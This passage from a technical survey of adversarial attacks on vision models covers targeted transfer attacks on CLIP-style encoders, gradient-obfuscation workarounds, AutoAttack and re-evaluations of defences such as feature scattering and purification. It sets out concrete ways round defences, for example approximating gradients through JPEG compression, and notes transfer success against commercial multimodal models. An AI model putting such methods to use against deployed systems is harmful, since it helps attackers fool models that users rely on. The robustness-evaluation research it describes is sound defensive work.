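The theorem's assumptions contain much of its conclusion. The first implies that every cluster's nearest match is its correct partner. Choosing the nearest match would then work too, so the theorem shows no advantage for transport over that simpler rule. The two-patch example, in which transport and nearest matching disagree, violates this assumption. The second assumption is that the surrogate's correct pairs are also the useful ones on the victim, which is what a transfer attack needs to be true.

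The proof also covers only one ordinary gradient step with balanced transport, while the attack takes 300 steps with relaxed transport. The main ablations compare transport against no patch matching, rather than against uniform matching. Uniform matching is a weak baseline anyway, because the average cosine over all patch pairs equals the dot product of the two images' average patch directions, so it adds little to the whole-image term.

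### When closeness does not produce the target

All these attacks measure progress by how similar the altered picture is to the target on the surrogate. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether more similarity means more success.

Sawai and Zhou attacked a CLIP encoder with a budget of 32/255, then passed the embeddings to a zero-shot classifier and to two captioning models trained on that encoder. Raising the similarity to a target prompt fooled the classifier every time. But under a lenient top-ten test, the captions were close to the target class for only 44.0% of images with one captioning model and 55.7% with the other. On ImageBind, caption success rose from 22% at a similarity of 0.3 to 48% at 0.6, but fell to 45% at 0.7.

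On CLIP, as the similarity to the target text rose, the embedding moved away from the region of images and towards that of texts. The method that Sawai and Zhou propose, GapAttack, rewards the embedding for staying on the image side. If $t$ is the target text's embedding and $g$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the centre of the images to the centre of the texts, it maximises

$$v \cdot t + \lambda\,(t - v)\cdot g \;=\; v \cdot (t - \lambda g) + \text{constant}.$$

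The rearrangement on the right shows that this is still a feature-point objective, with the target shifted towards the images. The shift raised caption success to 57.4% and 64.9%, while a shift in a random direction lowered it. Combining the shift with several targets did not help on these images, with success rates of 53.4% and 60.3%. This fits the analysis of Zhang and colleagues, because the attacker knew the exact prompt and so did not need to cover unseen phrasings.

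With a third captioner, trained on text embeddings, the attack succeeded for 72.0% of images when the embedding stayed on the image side and 57.4% when it moved to the text side. The benefit therefore does not come simply from keeping the embedding in the region where the captioner was trained.

Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, asked whether a separate model can recognize the target class in the altered image. They attacked six encoders, four of them adversarially trained, by raising the image's similarity to the target class's text and lowering its similarity to the true class. They then checked the altered images with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier that was not used in the attack.

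They measure evidence as the rise in the target's logit relative to all the others, minus the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes, so that a general disturbance of the scores does not count. If the target rises by 3 and the random classes by 0.5 on average, the evidence is 2.5. For comparison, they blended source pictures half and half with real photographs of the target class, which gave 5.37. A repeat on other images gave 4.65.

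| Encoder | Similarity to target at 64/255 | Evidence at 16/255 | Evidence at 64/255 | Target in judge's top five at 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| FARE (robust) | 0.38 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TRADES (robust) | 0.32 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| PMG (robust) | 0.32 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA (robust) | 0.32 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 26.7% |

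Ordinary CLIP reached the highest similarity, but the judge could recognise almost no trace of the target. The robust encoders reached lower similarities and left much more of the target recognisable, though only at budgets of 16/255 and above. SigLIP was low on both measures, so similarity and recognisability had no consistent relation, positive or negative, across the six encoders. No encoder reached the reference level of 5.37. The best two lie between the two estimates of that level, and Yang and Zhou leave those cases undecided.

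Within a single robust encoder, images that gained more similarity also tended to show more evidence, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. For ordinary CLIP, the correlation was about zero. A longer attack on CLIP at 64/255 raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, but the evidence fell slightly.

These results agree with the earlier finding that slightly robust surrogates transfer better. But the encoders are released models that differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot show that adversarial training is the cause.

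Differences between the attacks probably explain why the result for CLIP was near zero while attacks built largely on CLIP succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on commercial models. Yang and Zhou used one encoder, a text target and 20 steps, while the commercial tests used three or more encoders, a picture target and 300 steps. FRA-Attack lost most of its success when it used only one encoder. A perturbation that has to work on several encoders cannot rely as heavily on the quirks of any one. The commercial models may also be more similar to the surrogates than a ResNet-50 is, since many multimodal models use encoders trained in a similar way to CLIP.

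## What each objective shows when defences are tested

Researchers also use these attacks to measure how robust a model is. They attack every image in a test set within a fixed perturbation budget, usually counting any wrong answer as a success, and report the share that the model still classifies correctly, called the robust accuracy. This figure is only an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a different attack might succeed where the first one failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while its developer has to show that no attack can succeed.

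### What a failed attack proves

A gradient attack can fail because there is no adversarial example within the budget, or because the gradients do not lead to one. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on uninformative gradients, which they call obfuscated gradients. They describe three causes and a way round each:

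- The defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs that step normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when working backwards.
- The defence changes the input or the network at random, so the gradient from a single run misleads. The attacker averages over many runs.
- The defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the chain.

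With these methods they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

They also list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients: a single-step attack beats an iterated one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, an attack with no budget limit still fails on some images, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, and a larger budget does not increase success. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list does not cover every case.

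A failed transfer attack is even weaker evidence that a defence works, since the perturbation may depend on details of the surrogate model. *RaPA* (2025) reports that removing the 0.5% of ResNet-50's weights that mattered most to an adversarial example cut the attack's success rate by more than 46%. Removing those weights also damages the network, but it adds no defence.

### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

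Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test called AutoAttack. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four of these attacks:

- projected gradient descent on cross-entropy, with a step size that halves when progress stalls
- the same solver with a rescaled margin loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
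- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

The second loss avoids cross-entropy's rounding problem. For a correctly classified image, its untargeted form is

$$L = -\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the three highest logits in order. The attacker raises $L$ towards zero, where the top two classes tie. With logits of 20, 10 and 8, $L$ is −10/12, or about −0.83. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged, so a defence cannot hide the gradient by inflating its scores. On one defended model with 81.3% ordinary accuracy, the cross-entropy attack left 79.7%, while AutoAttack left 40.2%.

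Each of the other three attacks failed badly on at least one model. The cross-entropy attack left one defence with 89.5% accuracy, while the rescaled margin loss and FAB each reduced its accuracy to zero. FAB left a second model's accuracy unchanged at 79.3%, but Square Attack cut it to 20.4%. Square Attack left a third model with 71.4% accuracy, while the rescaled margin loss left it with 0.5%.

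For 48 of 49 defended models without random components, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of these models.

Trying several target classes also matters. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) used this approach to reduce an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model to 44.03% accuracy. AutoAttack later reduced the same model to 44.04%. Such close agreement between different attacks is better evidence of robustness than the failure of a single attack.

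### Where a feature loss helps

None of AutoAttack's four attacks uses a feature loss; all of them work from the model's output. Adding an attack that uses one could not raise the measured robust accuracy, because an image counts as non-robust if any attack succeeds. A feature loss is most likely to help when the last few layers make the gradients uninformative, since it is computed at an earlier layer and bypasses them. Switching from probabilities to logits is often a simpler way to solve the same problem.

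A feature loss cannot bypass a defence that acts on the input, such as image compression, because every gradient must pass back through the defence to reach the pixels, whichever layer it starts from.

A feature loss is the natural white-box test for face-recognition systems and image encoders without class scores. It is also a useful addition when testing classifiers, but a failed feature attack is little evidence that the classifier is robust, because matching the target's features does not guarantee the target's label.

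### TTP against robustly trained networks

TTP, the generator trained to match a target class, has been tested against several defences in transfer attacks. Naseer and colleagues trained it on ordinary ResNets and tested it on ResNet-50s trained on adversarial examples. They list the perturbation limits used to train two of these models as 0.5 and 1, without a unit. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), which introduced the models, gives the limits as 0.5/255 and 1/255, which are half a brightness level and one level. TTP's budget of 16/255 was 32 and 16 times the largest changes these models were trained to withstand.

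The table gives targeted success rates over ten target classes. CDA is the generator trained with a boundary loss.

| Budget and attack | Trained at 0.5/255 | Trained at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255, CDA | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 16/255, TTP | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| 16/255, TTP with four surrogates | 14.2% | 1.2% |
| 32/255, CDA | 27.6% | 6.7% |
| 32/255, TTP | 46.8% | 16.4% |
| 32/255, TTP with four surrogates | 70.2% | 34.2% |

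Very light adversarial training blocked most targeted transfer at the usual budget and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 76.2% to 73.7% or 72.1%. AugMix, which trains on randomly altered images, gave much less protection, as TTP still succeeded on 73.1% of images.

These low rates do not show that the models are robust at 16/255, because they count only images misclassified as the target class. An attacker with access to the model's own gradients would also probably do much better. Under AutoAttack, an adversarially trained ImageNet model kept only 27.6% accuracy at 4/255, a quarter of TTP's smaller budget.

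TTP still outperformed CDA on both models. This may be because TTP's patterns depend less on fragile features, but the two generators also differ in ways other than their objective.

### Compression, blurring and purification

Naseer and colleagues also put defences in front of ordinary VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 networks and attacked them with generators trained without any information about the defences. They tested JPEG compression, a version of JPEG designed for neural networks, a median blur over 5-by-5 blocks of pixels, and a purifying network called NRP. The defender trains NRP with a feature loss to bring a perturbed image's features back to those of the clean image.

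At perturbation budgets up to 16/255, NRP was the most effective defence against TTP, and ordinary JPEG compression was the least effective. NRP's protection fell quickly as the budget grew, and blurring worked best at the larger budgets, up to 32/255. TTP outperformed GAP and CDA, the two generators trained with a boundary loss, against every defence.

Blurring lowered ordinary accuracy the most, by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 5 to 7 for JPEG and 2 to 3 for NRP. This damage may explain part of its apparent strength as a defence. If blurring made the network answer at random, almost every targeted attack would fail, but the answers would be no more accurate.

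These tests measure protection against an attacker who does not adapt. An attacker who knows about the compression can use the first method of Athalye and colleagues. The attacker compresses the image, computes the gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image as if compression had changed nothing.

More recent studies also test diffusion purification, which mixes some noise into the image and then removes it with an image-generating model. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) tests its attack against this defence, NRP and adversarial training. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports attack success rates on CIFAR-10 of 65.4% against JPEG, 83.7% against NRP and 88.3% against diffusion purification. JPEG was therefore the strongest of these three defences, although it was the weakest against TTP. The two tests used different attacks and images, so a ranking of defences under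 one attack may not hold under another.

### Training on scattered features

A defender can also use these objectives to make training examples. Ordinary adversarial training uses a boundary loss to perturb each image, then trains the network to classify the result correctly. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, argue that these perturbations all move images toward the current decision boundary and may neglect other directions that matter for robustness. The perturbation can also reveal the correct label, so that the network learns to classify images from the perturbation instead of their original content.

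Their method perturbs a whole batch of images together and uses no labels. Write $f_i$ for the network's output on clean image $i$, just before the softmax, and $f'_j$ for its output on perturbed image $j$. The distance between the two sets is

$$D = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\big(1 - \cos(f_i, f'_j)\big),$$

where $T$ pairs the two sets by optimal transport and gives every image equal weight. The perturbation makes $D$ as large as possible within the budget. Unlike TTP, it pushes images away from a distribution instead of towards one, and the batch mixes many classes.

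If the perturbation swaps the features of two clean images whose feature vectors are at right angles, both images move a long way in feature space, but the set of feature vectors stays the same. Optimal transport then pairs each vector with its identical partner, so $D$ is 0. If both images instead move to a third direction at right angles to the first two, every pair has a transport cost of 1 and $D$ is 1. The objective therefore rewards moving the batch away from the features of its clean images, but not swapping features within the batch.

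Zhang and Wang took one step of this kind per batch, with a budget of 8/255, and trained the network to give the perturbed images their correct labels. They also used strong label smoothing, which moves about half of each label's weight from the correct class to the others.

On CIFAR-10, the new model had a reported ordinary accuracy of 90.0% and a robust accuracy of 70.5% after 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Standard adversarial training scored 85.7% and 44.9%. A 100-step attack using a margin loss lowered the new model's robust accuracy to 60.6%, still about 15 points ahead of standard adversarial training.

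The model also passed two of the usual checks. Iterated attacks were stronger than single-step ones, and transfer attacks were weaker than white-box ones. Transfer attacks left accuracy at 89.0% with an undefended surrogate and 81.6% with a second copy of the defended model. One hint of trouble was that accuracy after 100 steps was 68.6% with the cross-entropy loss but 60.6% with the margin loss. On the standard model, the same two attacks gave accuracies within a point of each other.

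### What stronger attacks measured

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released model and on one with standard adversarial training. The table shows each model's remaining accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 44.8% | 64.4% |
| Rescaled margin, nine targets | 44.3% | 37.3% |
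| FAB, nine targets | 44.8% | 38.5% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 59.1% |
| All four together | 44.0% | 36.6% |

Feature scattering leads by almost 20 points under cross-entropy but trails by more than 7 under the full test. Much of the drop comes from the nine targets, since the rescaled margin loss without them left accuracy at 49.0%.

An attack that uses only the predicted label also exposed the problem. *RayS* (2020) describes a method that flips the direction of the perturbation in one block of pixels after another, keeping each flip that brings the decision boundary closer. On 1,000 images, it reduced the feature-scattering model's accuracy to 44.5%, compared with 70.4% for projected gradient descent with full access to the model. On the standard model, the gradient attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 50.6%, compared with 54.0% for RayS. A black-box attack that beats a white-box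 one is one of the five warning signs, but the weaker transfer attacks that Zhang and Wang tried had not produced this sign.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Imbalanced Gradients*. The margin loss has two terms, one for lowering the correct class's logit and one for raising the highest logit among the other classes. When the gradients of these terms point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the direction of the step, even if moving that way doesn't lead to a misclassification. In their example with a single input number, the larger gradient moves the input to one end of its allowed range, where the model still classifies it correctly, although it would have been misclassified at the other end.

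The attack follows only one of the margin loss's two terms for the first 20 steps, then the whole loss for the remaining 80. It switches which term it starts with between restarts. It reduced the feature-scattering model's accuracy to 42.2%, compared with 69.4% under ordinary projected gradient descent. A combination of four attacks reduced it to 36.3%.

Ma and colleagues suspect that label smoothing is a common cause, and tested it separately. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 45.3% to 51.2%, but accuracy under their attack stayed almost the same, at 44.7% and 44.5%. Without adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 0% to 10.9%, but accuracy under their attack stayed at 0%.

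### Training on one objective and testing on another

The feature-scattering model keeps 36.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ordinary projected gradient descent reduces an undefended network's accuracy to zero. Training on examples made without labels therefore gives some protection against attacks that directly target the decision boundary.

These results don't show that distribution-based examples are worse for training than boundary-based ones. In Zhang and Wang's comparison, the standard method used seven attack steps per batch and theirs used one, and the methods also differed in label smoothing. Inflated first results also occur in defences that don't use optimal transport. Sensible adversarial training stops each training attack once the loss reaches a threshold, and its robust accuracy fell from a reported 57.2% to 34.2% under AutoAttack.

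The re-evaluation also weakens Zhang and Wang's evidence for optimal transport. They trained models that differed only in how clean and perturbed images were paired. Under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, the model trained with optimal transport scored 70.5%, compared with 57.5% for pairing each image with its own perturbed copy and 57.1% for pairing all images equally. But this same attack overstated the final model's robustness by more than 30 points, so the 13-point advantage could reflect either real robustness or gradients that are harder to follow. Running AutoAttack on all three models would distinguish between these explanations.
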